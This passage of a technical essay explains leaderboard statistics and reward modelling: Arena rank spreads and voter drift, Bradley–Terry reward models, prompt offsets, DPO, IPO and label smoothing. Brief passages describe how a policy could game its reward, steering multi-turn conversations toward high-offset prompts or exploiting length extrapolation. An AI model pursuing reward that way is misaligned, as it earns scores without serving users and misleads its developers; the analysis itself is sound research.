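In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to swap two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at the top. On MT-Bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, changing the leader required removing 83 of 2,575 votes.

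A handful of results also decided the MAAC's ratings in college hockey, but that was because the MAAC lacked links to other conferences. Arena's ratings were stable, and its two leaders had plenty of votes but were almost tied. For a model with 2,000 votes against equally rated opponents, removing one loss raises the rating by only about 0.17 points, while the standard error is about 8. Two votes can therefore decide first place only when the gap between the leaders is a small fraction of its uncertainty.

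Arena now gives each model a rank spread as well as a rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The top six models in *Arena-Rank*'s example show how this works:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread among the ten listed |
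|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118–1131 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082–1114 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078–1108 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073–1086 | 2–9 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March version | 1078 | 1071–1085 | 2–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1075 | 1065–1085 | 2–10 |

The ratings show a clear leader but no clear order among the next few models. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-placed model by 7 points, which gave it only a 51% chance of winning a vote between them. It led the 15th-placed model by 34 points, which gave it a 55% chance.

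Rank spreads don't protect against manipulation, because the intervals are calculated as if every vote were honest. *Leaderboard Hacking* argues that a leaderboard that uses the Bradley–Terry model is vulnerable even if its operators act in good faith. The Virginia prison's ratings became unreliable partly because the same people kept playing one another. Arena chooses the pairs itself and hides the models' names, but a voter can ask a model who made it. The site removes votes from such conversations, which are less than 4% of the total. It also limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and since September 2025 it has excluded people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

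### Voters who grow harder to please

Chess ratings can drift because the players change. Chen and colleagues asked whether Arena's voters had changed while the models stayed the same. They tracked the share of voters who chose "both are bad" across 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions.

For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the 14 pairs compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. The same voters became harsher over time, so changes in who voted don't explain the rise. Harder prompts are also a less likely cause, because the rise remained after adjusting for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. But that adjustment relies on labels, because the public data don't include the prompts' text.

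The voters' preferences between the two models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change on average. This helps a system built on comparisons, but the ratings can still shift because LMSYS's code counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose the stronger model always wins 70% of the votes that pick a winner, and there are no ordinary ties. As the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the fitted gap between the models falls from 122 points to 110. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves those votes out, which avoids the problem but discards the voters' judgement that neither answer was good enough.

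Fixed models also make it possible to measure the drift. Chen's team used the votes on other models to estimate how harsh voters were each month, then subtracted this estimate from each model's own results. This reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. Regan and Haworth needed a chess program and a theory of human error to find a comparable reference for chess.

The drift also matters when developers train on old votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has since July 2026 also ranked models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. A reward model scores individual answers, and almost every answer in those votes appeared in only one comparison.

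## How can a reward model learn from responses compared only once?

In preference datasets made for training, as in Arena's votes, most responses appear in only one comparison. A developer who gave each response its own rating, as chess systems do for players, would therefore learn almost nothing. Reward models trained on these datasets still work because they score features that many responses share.

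### Thousands of separate pairs

Each label in HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from Anthropic, records a choice between two responses to one prompt. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, labelled by GPT-4. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train on both the full UltraFeedback and a popular version with one pair per prompt, in which the preferred response is the best of the four. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* in which three to five annotators judged each pair.

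| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Comparisons per response | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback, all responses | 4 | 3, if GPT-4's labels rank all four | 1 |
| UltraFeedback, pairs only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2 | 1 | 3–5, merged into one |

The comparison graph for HH-RLHF consists of about 160,000 unconnected pairs of responses, and the graph for the full UltraFeedback consists of separate groups of four. More labels for the same pairs wouldn't connect these groups. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that no amount of data can rank two items from unconnected groups.

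Extra labels could at least be used to estimate the gap within a pair. If two annotators prefer one response and a third prefers the other, the odds are 2 to 1 and the estimated gap is 0.69 logits. But Wang and colleagues average the three most similar judgements of each pair, then discard pairs on which even these three disagree widely (10%) or average to no preference (22%). This raises a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. It also leaves a single winner in every remaining pair and removes many close contests, which carry the most information about the size of a gap.

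### A hundred thousand players

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 responses in 50,000 pairs, with one label per pair. Connecting all the responses in a single comparison graph would take at least 99,999 comparisons, about twice as many as the dataset has.

If each response had its own rating, every pair would fail Ford's condition, as E and F did when they met once and played nobody else. *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) notes that the model needs one extra condition for each connected part of the graph, to fix the level of the ratings in that part. This dataset would require 50,000 of these arbitrary choices, compared with one for a chess federation whose graph is connected.

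Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model also has to score responses written after the labels were collected. Even perfect ratings for these 100,000 responses wouldn't include scores for those.

### Rating features instead of responses

Sports statisticians faced a similar problem with teams that had played few matches or none. In 1973 A. Springall proposed writing a competitor's strength as a weighted sum of measurable features. The American chess federation also uses a measurable feature, age, to give a newcomer a starting rating.

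For a response y to a prompt x, with features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the score is

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁ × difference in φ₁ + w₂ × difference in φ₂ + …)

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the differences between two responses' features. The unknowns are now the weights, one per feature. With 2,000 features, 50,000 labels provide 25 labels per weight, compared with half a label per response before.

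Butler and Whelan observe that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model is a special case of logistic regression. Each player has a feature that equals 1 for that player and 0 for everyone else, and the weight on that feature is the player's rating. Because no two players share a feature, a game between E and F contains no information about A. But responses can share features such as length, so a label on two responses of different lengths is evidence about the effect of length in every other pair.

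### Three pairs and two weights

Suppose we have three prompts with two responses each, and annotators label each pair once. We describe every response by two features: its number of examples and its length in hundreds of words.

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference in examples | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 examples, 300 words | 1 example, 300 words | +1 | 0 |
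| 2 | 1 example, 200 words | 1 example, 100 words | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 example, 100 words | 2 examples, 300 words | −1 | −2 |

The log-likelihood of the three labels is

log σ(w₁) + log σ(w₂) + log σ(−w₁ − 2w₂)

At its maximum, the slope for each weight is zero. Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the fitted chances of the three labels, this gives two equations:

(1 − p₁) − (1 − p₃) = 0

(1 − p₂) − 2(1 − p₃) = 0

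The solution is w₁ = ln 2 and w₂ = −ln 2, or 0.69 and −0.69 logits. Each extra example doubles the odds that people will prefer a response, and each extra hundred words halves them. The fitted chances of the three labels are 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which satisfy both equations.

The six responses form three unconnected pairs, and each pair would have an infinite rating gap if we rated it alone. Together, the three pairs determine both weights, which we can use to predict the outcome for responses that no annotator has compared. For example, suppose one response has three examples and 400 words, and another has one example and 100 words. The first response's extra 300 words outweigh its two extra examples, so the model scores it 0.69 logits lower, which gives it a 1-in-3 chance of winning.

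Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give the general condition for this. The differences between compared responses must point in enough independent directions to determine every weight, whether or not the graph is connected. Their smallest example has two features and two unconnected pairs. The reward gap is the sum of the two weights in one pair and their difference in the other, so the true preference probabilities determine both weights.

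Real labels are noisy, so Li and Xu also consider when a finite estimate exists. None exists if some set of weights agrees with every label. With only the first two prompts in the table, for example, fitting could raise both weights without limit. The third label prevents this because the preferred response is shorter and has fewer examples. Strong connection has the same role in the ordinary model, where a finite fit also requires upsets, but in the reward model they can come from any pair in the dataset.

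The theory of precision also carries over. In the ordinary model, the variance of an estimated gap is the effective resistance, calculated from the graph Laplacian. With shared features, Li and Xu's information matrix takes the Laplacian's place:

H = sum over labels of p(1 − p)zzᵀ

variance of a predicted gap = dᵀH⁻¹d

Here z lists the feature differences in a labelled pair, and d lists those in the pair we want to predict. With the three labels, the standard errors of the weights are 1.94 and 1.22 logits, far larger than the weights. If the dataset had a hundred pairs of each kind with the same preferences, the standard errors would fall to 0.19 and 0.12, although each of the 600 responses would still have only one comparison.

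### From two features to a neural network

A reward model gets its features from a language model. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, take its internal representation at the end of a response, and add a layer that turns this long list of numbers into one score. The layer computes a weighted sum, as in Springall's model, but training usually adjusts the features as well as the weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry reward model as the canonical kind.

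A reward model gets most of its knowledge from earlier training. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher. Their basic Bradley–Terry model, trained on only 6,766 pairs, scored 91.5%. The original Llama model, which had seen none of these pairs, scored 84.0% when asked to judge the responses. So the model mainly learned from the labels how to use distinctions it could already make.

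This approach assumes that the features capture everything relevant about a response. Fang and colleagues describe a more general model in which an item's strength has one part explained by its features and another specific to the item. Reward modelling sets the item-specific part to zero. The chess federation gives newcomers a starting rating based on age, then corrects it using their own games. A reward model has no individual ratings to correct, so two responses with the same features get the same score.

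Counting weights is also no longer reassuring when the function is a neural network. Sun and colleagues train a fairly small network, with layers of 1,024 and 512 units, on at most 40,000 labels, but the connections between those two layers alone have 524,288 weights. A network with that many weights may be able to fit every label, in which case the likelihood has no maximum and further training keeps widening the gaps between scores. The scores then depend partly on when training stops, which in Sun and colleagues' experiments is when progress stalls.

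### What Sun, Shen and Ton proved

Their main theorem addresses this case. It states that, as the number of labelled pairs grows, a suitable network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones. The proof requires several assumptions:

1. A fixed, known embedding turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, and the true reward is a function of those numbers.
2. That function is smooth, so similar embeddings have similar rewards.
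3. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and pairs with nearly certain outcomes are rare.
4. The network has the right depth and width for the amount of data, a limited number of non-zero weights, and no weight larger than 1.
5. Training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

Nothing in this list requires a response to appear twice or the comparison graph to be connected. Smoothness links responses much as common opponents link chess players, because labels on similar responses provide information about one another.

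The theorem measures error with a capped version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from true ones. Apart from logarithmic factors, its bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d))

where n is the number of labels, β measures the smoothness of the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare the nearly certain pairs are. If α is 1, β is 2 and the embedding has four numbers, a hundred times as many labels reduce the bound by a factor of ten. With 2,000 numbers, which is a more realistic size, the exponent is only −0.002, and halving the bound would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many labels. The theorem therefore explains how learning from separate pairs is possible in principle, but it can't explain why a few thousand labels are enough in practice. A likely reason is that people's preferences depend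 on far fewer than 2,000 directions in the embedding, which the theorem doesn't assume.

The guarantee also concerns probabilities, and reward gaps are harder to estimate. A small error in a predicted probability p produces an error in the reward gap 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. If p is off by 0.1 percentage points, the gap is off by 0.004 logits when the two responses are evenly matched, but by about 0.1 logits when the preferred response wins 99% of the time.

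The third assumption also depends on how people label. In the longer version of the paper, Sun, Shen and Ton suppose every annotator gives a definite answer and the randomness comes from differences between annotators. Those differences must follow a logistic distribution and be independent from one comparison to the next. Real annotators label many pairs and have steady tastes, as Bradley and Terry's two pork judges did, so their labels are unlikely to be fully independent.

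Sun and colleagues also question whether a developer needs accurate probabilities, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly to pick the best one. They tried a simpler method that ignores the pairing and trains a classifier to predict whether a response won or lost. They used another reward model to label responses to the prompts in HH-RLHF, with controlled amounts of noise. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 answers to new prompts. The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

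This is surprising from a chess perspective, because a classifier of this kind resembles a raw winning percentage, which put Dana above Boris in the five-player example. Ignoring the opponent may do less harm here because the same language model wrote both responses in a pair, so no response faced systematically stronger opponents than another answer to the same prompt.

### A free constant for every prompt

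Even unlimited labels would leave part of a reward model's scores undetermined. Take any reward function r and add a constant c(x), the prompt offset, to the scores of all responses to prompt x. The difference between two responses A and B to that prompt becomes

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The offset cancels, so every label comparing two responses to the same prompt has the same probability as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. In the earlier example, a network scored two explanations of the blue sky at 1.3 and 0.5, and the loss was 0.37. Scores of 11.3 and 10.5 would give the same loss.

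Each prompt forms a separate rating pool because its responses are compared only with each other. In an informal account of their paper, Sun, Shen and Ton liken this to young footballers who play only in their own cities.

Shared features narrow this freedom but do not supply the missing evidence. In the table with three prompts, the weights give the preferred response to prompt 1 a score of −0.69 and the preferred response to prompt 3 a score of 0. The response to prompt 3 is therefore better by 0.69 logits, if length and examples are all that matter and they matter equally for every prompt. The labels don't test this difference, because none of them compares responses to different prompts. If people were generally less satisfied with responses to prompt 3, perhaps because the question was harder, the labels would look the same.

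A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, is the same for both responses in every pair, so training a linear model would never change that feature's weight. In a neural network, the same internal units process prompts and responses, so training also shifts the prompts' reward offsets, but only as a side effect of fitting differences between responses to the same prompt.

### When does the offset matter?

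The offset does no harm when a developer generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, because adding 10 to every score does not change their ranking.

It is also harmless in the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a language model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, usually its own earlier version. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two (this β is unrelated to the smoothness above). Hong and colleagues go through the standard proof that the best policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the possible answers, is

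π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A prompt offset multiplies every term exp(r(x, y)/β) by the same factor exp(c(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by that factor too, so the two cancel. If the two answers about the sky are the only ones possible, are equally likely at first, and β is 0.5, the best policy gives the first one 83% of the time, with or without an extra 10 points.

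This depends on the prompts being chosen by someone other than the model. In a long conversation, the model's replies become part of the next prompt. If training sums the scores over several turns, the model can raise its total by steering the conversation towards contexts with a high offset, even if its answers there are no better.

The offset also matters whenever a developer compares a reward model's scores across prompts, for example to keep the better two of four responses as training data.

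| Response | Score | Score with an offset of −2 for prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Prompt 2, response C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Prompt 2, response D | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first column of scores selects A and B, and the second selects A and C. Both columns give A a 69% chance of beating B and C a 71% chance of beating D, so no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt could show which selection is right. Using a fixed threshold, such as blocking every answer that scores below 1, has the same problem.

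Two language models' average scores can be compared safely only if both models answer the same prompts, because each prompt's offset then enters both averages equally and cancels in the difference. If the models answer different prompts, or if a company tracks one model's average score while its users' questions change, the offsets can make the averages differ even when the responses are equally good.

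One remedy is to score a reference answer to each prompt and subtract that score from the scores of the other responses, which removes the offset. The difference measures how much better a response is than its reference, so comparisons between prompts are fair only if the references are equally good. To learn the offsets, a developer would need labels that compare answers to different prompts, which the theory of Sun and colleagues allows.

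### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, turns the formula for the best policy around and treats the language model's own probabilities as a reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the preference labels. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so the implicit rewards for a prompt can't all shift by the same constant. DPO therefore seems to remove the prompt offset.

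Hong and colleagues show that DPO still has a problem with answers that appear in no comparison. If the data never include some answer and the DPO loss has a minimum, more than one policy reaches that minimum, but only one of them is the best policy in the formula above.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives A and B a probability of 40% each and C 20%. People have compared only A and B, many times, and prefer A two thirds of the time. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model makes A twice as likely as B.

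| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 26.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

All three policies have the same loss, although the third almost always gives C, an answer that nobody has judged. C is an isolated player in the comparison graph, and the best policy depends on how good C is. A real prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, and the data usually cover two. With a single label, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap between the two answers always lowers it.

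The proposition assumes that the probability of each answer can be adjusted freely. A real network has shared weights and starts from the reference model, so ordinary training is unlikely to reach the third policy by chance. But Hong and colleagues found signs of the problem. They paired prompts with answers to unrelated questions, which people would almost never prefer. A policy that matched the true rewards should give these answers much lower implicit rewards than ordinary rejected ones. After DPO training, the implicit rewards of the unrelated answers were not substantially lower.

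Energy Preference Alignment, an alternative to DPO, also uses answers mismatched to the prompt as bad examples in training. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with this method won 19.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo after an adjustment for length, while the same model trained with DPO won 17.4%. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the comparisons. When training used all four UltraFeedback responses, the new method reached 22.0%, against 16.0% for a version of DPO that learns from rankings.

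These gains may not come from having a unique solution. A simple change to DPO, requiring a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected response, reached 22.3% using only pairs, even though it does nothing about answers outside the data. With the same margin, the new method scored 23.0%, so most of its advantage disappeared.

In the lay summary of the version published in 2025, Hong and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model adequate for training ordinary reward models and limit their objection to DPO. The contrast is smaller than this suggests, because an ordinary reward model also has to score answers unlike any in its data, and its labels don't determine those scores either. Unlike with DPO, though, a developer can inspect the scores before using them to train a language model.

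### Text unlike the training pairs

The example with three prompts shows how badly a reward model can extrapolate. The model's weights come from pairs that differ by at most 200 words. If two responses have the same number of examples but one is 2,000 words longer, the model gives million-to-one odds that the shorter one will be preferred. A hundred pairs of each kind would make the weight quite precise but leave this prediction unchanged. A language model trained to maximise this score would learn to write a string of examples with hardly any words around them.

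The formula for the variance of a predicted gap flags only some unreliable predictions. The variance becomes infinite if two responses differ in a feature that never differed within a training pair, such as the language they are written in. But the formula assumes that each extra hundred words has the same effect at any length, and no training pair tests that. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the source of the rejected responses also determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. These responses can come from the same model as the preferred ones, from an earlier version, from people, or from a system designed to produce bad answers.

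Large datasets don't guarantee good performance on new text. Wang and colleagues cite tests on the part of RewardBench that requires a model to tell a great answer from a merely good one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback scored below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Even 70-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF scored no higher than 60%. Wang and colleagues' basic Bradley–Terry model reached 80.3% with less than a twentieth as many pairs, partly because it started from a newer language model. They mainly blame noisy labels in the older datasets, but these tests can't separate that cause from differences between the training text and the test text.

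Very strong preferences cause another kind of error. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment (2024)* examines predictions for a pair that the data don't contain. Suppose people prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that they prefer A to B 67% of the time. If a reward model learns 99.99% for the first pair instead of 99%, that prediction rises to 99.5%. If it learns 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. One label per pair can hardly distinguish these cases, because A would almost certainly win its only comparison with C in each case.

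## Do priors and uncertainty estimates help when a response has one label?

If an annotator compares two responses once and nobody compares either of them again, the maximum likelihood gap between their scores is infinite. A prior makes it finite. Suppose we give both scores, a for the preferred response and b for the rejected one, independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The best-fitting scores maximise

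log σ(a − b) − a²/2 − b²/2

At the maximum both slopes are zero, so a = 1 − σ(a − b) and b = −a. Writing d for the gap a − b, this gives

d/2 = 1 − σ(d)

The solution is d = 0.67 logits, or 117 Elo points. The preferred response then has a 66% chance of winning another comparison. Other priors give very different answers:

| Standard deviation of each score | Fitted gap (logits) | Chance of winning again |
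|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 2 | 1.48 | 81% |
| 10 | 3.91 | 98% |

A chess server can choose its starting deviation from past newcomers' results over several games, but this isn't possible with a dataset in which every response appears only once. If two responses come from the same source, each has a 50% chance of winning whether the scores are tightly bunched or widely spread, so the labels would look the same in all four rows. Only repeated comparisons or shared features can show which row is right.

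One label also leaves a lot of doubt about which response is better. With a prior variance of 1 for each response's score, the label reduces the standard deviation of the gap between the scores only from 1.41 to 1.21 logits, and the rejected response still has slightly more than a one in four chance of being the better one.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove that normal priors give exactly one set of best scores for any comparison graph. They also show that a better result never lowers a score, which rules out the trick that Pokémon Go players used against Glicko-2. Finally, they show that a single comparison has a limited effect on every score, which matters online because people often click on the wrong answer.

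### How long to train

An unregularised fit keeps widening the gap between two responses' scores as long as training continues. Suppose each response's score starts at zero, and each pass over the data moves both scores by 0.1 times the prediction error. This step size corresponds to an Elo K-factor of about 17.

| Passes over the label | Gap (logits) | Chance of winning again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 52% |
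| 8 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 99.5% |

Stopping after eight passes gives the same gap as the prior with variance 1. Early stopping therefore works like a prior whose strength depends on the learning rate and the number of passes. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) prove in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that after one step from equal scores, a response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Elo's rule gives the same result for a first rating period in which all players start with the same rating.

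A real reward model shares its weights among all responses, so this table can't tell us how many passes to train it for. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss on test data began to rise after one or two passes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a single pass as common practice, but notes that several recent projects got strong results with two or more. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports training some reward models for five passes with no significant fall in accuracy.

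These findings are compatible because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap. A model that is right about 70% of pairs and always gives its choice a 70% chance has an average loss of 0.61. If further training makes every gap five times as wide, the accuracy stays at 70% but the loss rises to 1.29, much worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving each response a 50% chance.

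Stretched gaps between scores do no harm if the developer only picks the highest-scoring answer, but they do in reinforcement learning, because multiplying the scores by five has the same effect as dividing the penalty for moving away from the reference model by five.

### Softening the labels

Label smoothing is a simple way to keep the gaps finite. It replaces a label of 1 with, say, 0.9, so the loss for a pair becomes

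−0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d)

This is lowest at d = ln 9, or 2.2 logits. Smoothing the label this much has the same effect as adding a ninth of a fictitious win for the rejected response. To get the gap of 0.67 logits, the developer would have to smooth the label down to 0.66.

Label smoothing treats every pair alike, whereas Zhu and colleagues wanted to soften the least reliable labels most. In their example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the maximum likelihood fit puts it infinitely far above the other two, and a language model trained to maximise these scores would always choose it.

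After each training pass, iterative data smoothing replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. When a pair has many labels, the model reaches the right prediction before the labels have changed much, but when a pair has only one, that label drifts towards 50% before the model has learned much from it. The method still depends on stopping training in time, because its equations settle only where every gap is zero.

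In HH-RLHF every pair has one label, so this contrast between common and rare pairs disappears. The pairs still differ in how many others resemble them, and the method weakens labels that contradict a common pattern while preserving those that fit it. In the experiments with neural networks, each update gave the model's prediction a weight of 0.7. After the first pass, if the model gives the response the annotator rejected more than a 71% chance of being preferred, the new label favours that response.

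Zhu and colleagues tested data smoothing on the responses in HH-RLHF, with labels simulated by a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Smaller reward models overfitted after one or two passes of ordinary training, but their test loss kept falling with data smoothing. The team then trained language models on the resulting scores and judged the models' quality with the 6-billion-parameter reward model. Quality started to decline within a few thousand steps with ordinary training but kept improving with data smoothing. This is good evidence that the method removes random noise. But the simulated labels all came from one model, so the experiment couldn't show what happens to the labels of people with minority tastes.

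### A fixed gap for direct preference optimisation

With one label on a pair, DPO's loss pushes the probability of the rejected answer towards zero, however large the penalty β for leaving the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that an answer that 80% of people prefer will often win all of its few comparisons, so this can easily happen by chance. They think ordinary reward models cause less trouble partly because developers never fit them fully. DPO has no separate reward model that a developer could stop training early.

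Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the preferred answer to its probability for the rejected one, minus the same log ratio for the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, and a single label marks the first as preferred.

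| Penalty β | First answer under DPO | First answer under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |

IPO uses the same least-squares method that Massey used to rate college football teams, but counts every win as a win by the same margin. If a share p of the labels on a pair favours one answer, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is finite even when all the labels agree (p = 1).

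Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. In one problem with three answers, each pair of answers had a single label, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top answer for every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking of two answers. With β = 0.5, the target is one logit. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes it about seven times as likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. It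 therefore shares DPO's problem with answers that appear in no comparison.

The best IPO policy also depends on each answer's average win rate against the other sampled answers, much as a player's raw winning percentage depends on their opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this property to study how the choice of pairs changes the trained model.

### Graded and tied labels

Annotators often express how strongly they prefer a response. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators chose among four strengths, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training merged the two strongest levels and discarded the other two.

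Liu and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number z between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and use the loss

−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d)

The score gap that best fits a label of 0.8 is ln 4, or 1.39 logits, so it is finite even without a prior, but the best-fitting gap for a label of 1 is still infinite.

Graded labels also contain less noise, as long as they are right on average. Suppose 75% of people prefer response A. A plain label is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.19. If annotators can also call a tie, half could answer 0.5 and half 1. The average is still 0.75, but the variance is only 0.06. With more levels at 0.2 and 0.8, the variance can fall to about 0.01.

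To test this, Liu and colleagues used a large reward model to simulate labels for a dataset of 80,000 pairs, then trained two small reward models. The table gives the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, which contains text from outside the training data.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
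| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Graded labels therefore helped mainly with unfamiliar text.

In a second experiment, a quarter of the training pairs were ties, with the total number unchanged. The Gemma model's loss fell from 6.48 to 0.60, but its accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.2% to 84.9%. The Llama model's accuracy hardly changed. Like extra training passes, ties mainly affected the size of the gaps.

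Real annotators may not produce labels like the simulation's, which drew every grade from a known probability. A person who answers "slightly better" is usually describing their own mild preference. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the grade a clear meaning, but it asks annotators to predict other people's choices as well as report their own.

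### Where does a reward model's deviation come from?

Like Elo, a standard reward model gives a score without an uncertainty estimate. Researchers have added uncertainty estimates in several ways, and these estimates measure different things.

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points. The average of their scores is used as the score, and the spread as its standard deviation. The prompt offset can make this spread meaningless. If two models' scores for a prompt differ by a constant 10, both give the same gap between any two answers, but their scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 7.1. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of these methods,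 uses the same penalty and notes that people often overlook the problem.

A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model's features fixed and puts a normal prior on the weights that turn them into a score. The deviation comes from Li and Xu's information matrix with one extra term:

H = sum over labels of p(1 − p)zzᵀ + λI

where λ is one divided by the prior variance. The variance of a gap is again dᵀH⁻¹d, but the prior keeps it finite even for a feature that never differed within a training pair.

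Other models predict a variance as a second output next to the score. *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as an estimate of the noise in people's choices, which would remain even with unlimited data.

In Glicko, only a player's own games can lower their rating deviation. In a reward model, one label lowers the uncertainty for every response with similar features. An unlabelled response can therefore have low uncertainty if it resembles many that people have compared, while an unusual response can have high uncertainty even after a comparison.

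This is sensible as long as the features work the same way on new text as on the old. In the example with three prompts, a hundred pairs of each kind and λ = 1 give a predicted gap of about 14 logits for an extra 2,000 words, with a standard error of 2.4. The standard error grows with distance from the training pairs, but even the end of the 95% interval nearest zero gives odds of thousands to one that people will prefer the shorter response.

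*RewardUQ* also has the same weakness as Glicko. It calculates a deviation for each response's score, then finds the widest plausible gap between two responses by moving one score up and the other down. This gap can be far too wide when the responses are nearly identical, because their scores share almost all of their error, as do the ratings of two players in an isolated chess club. Calculating the variance of the gap directly would avoid the problem.

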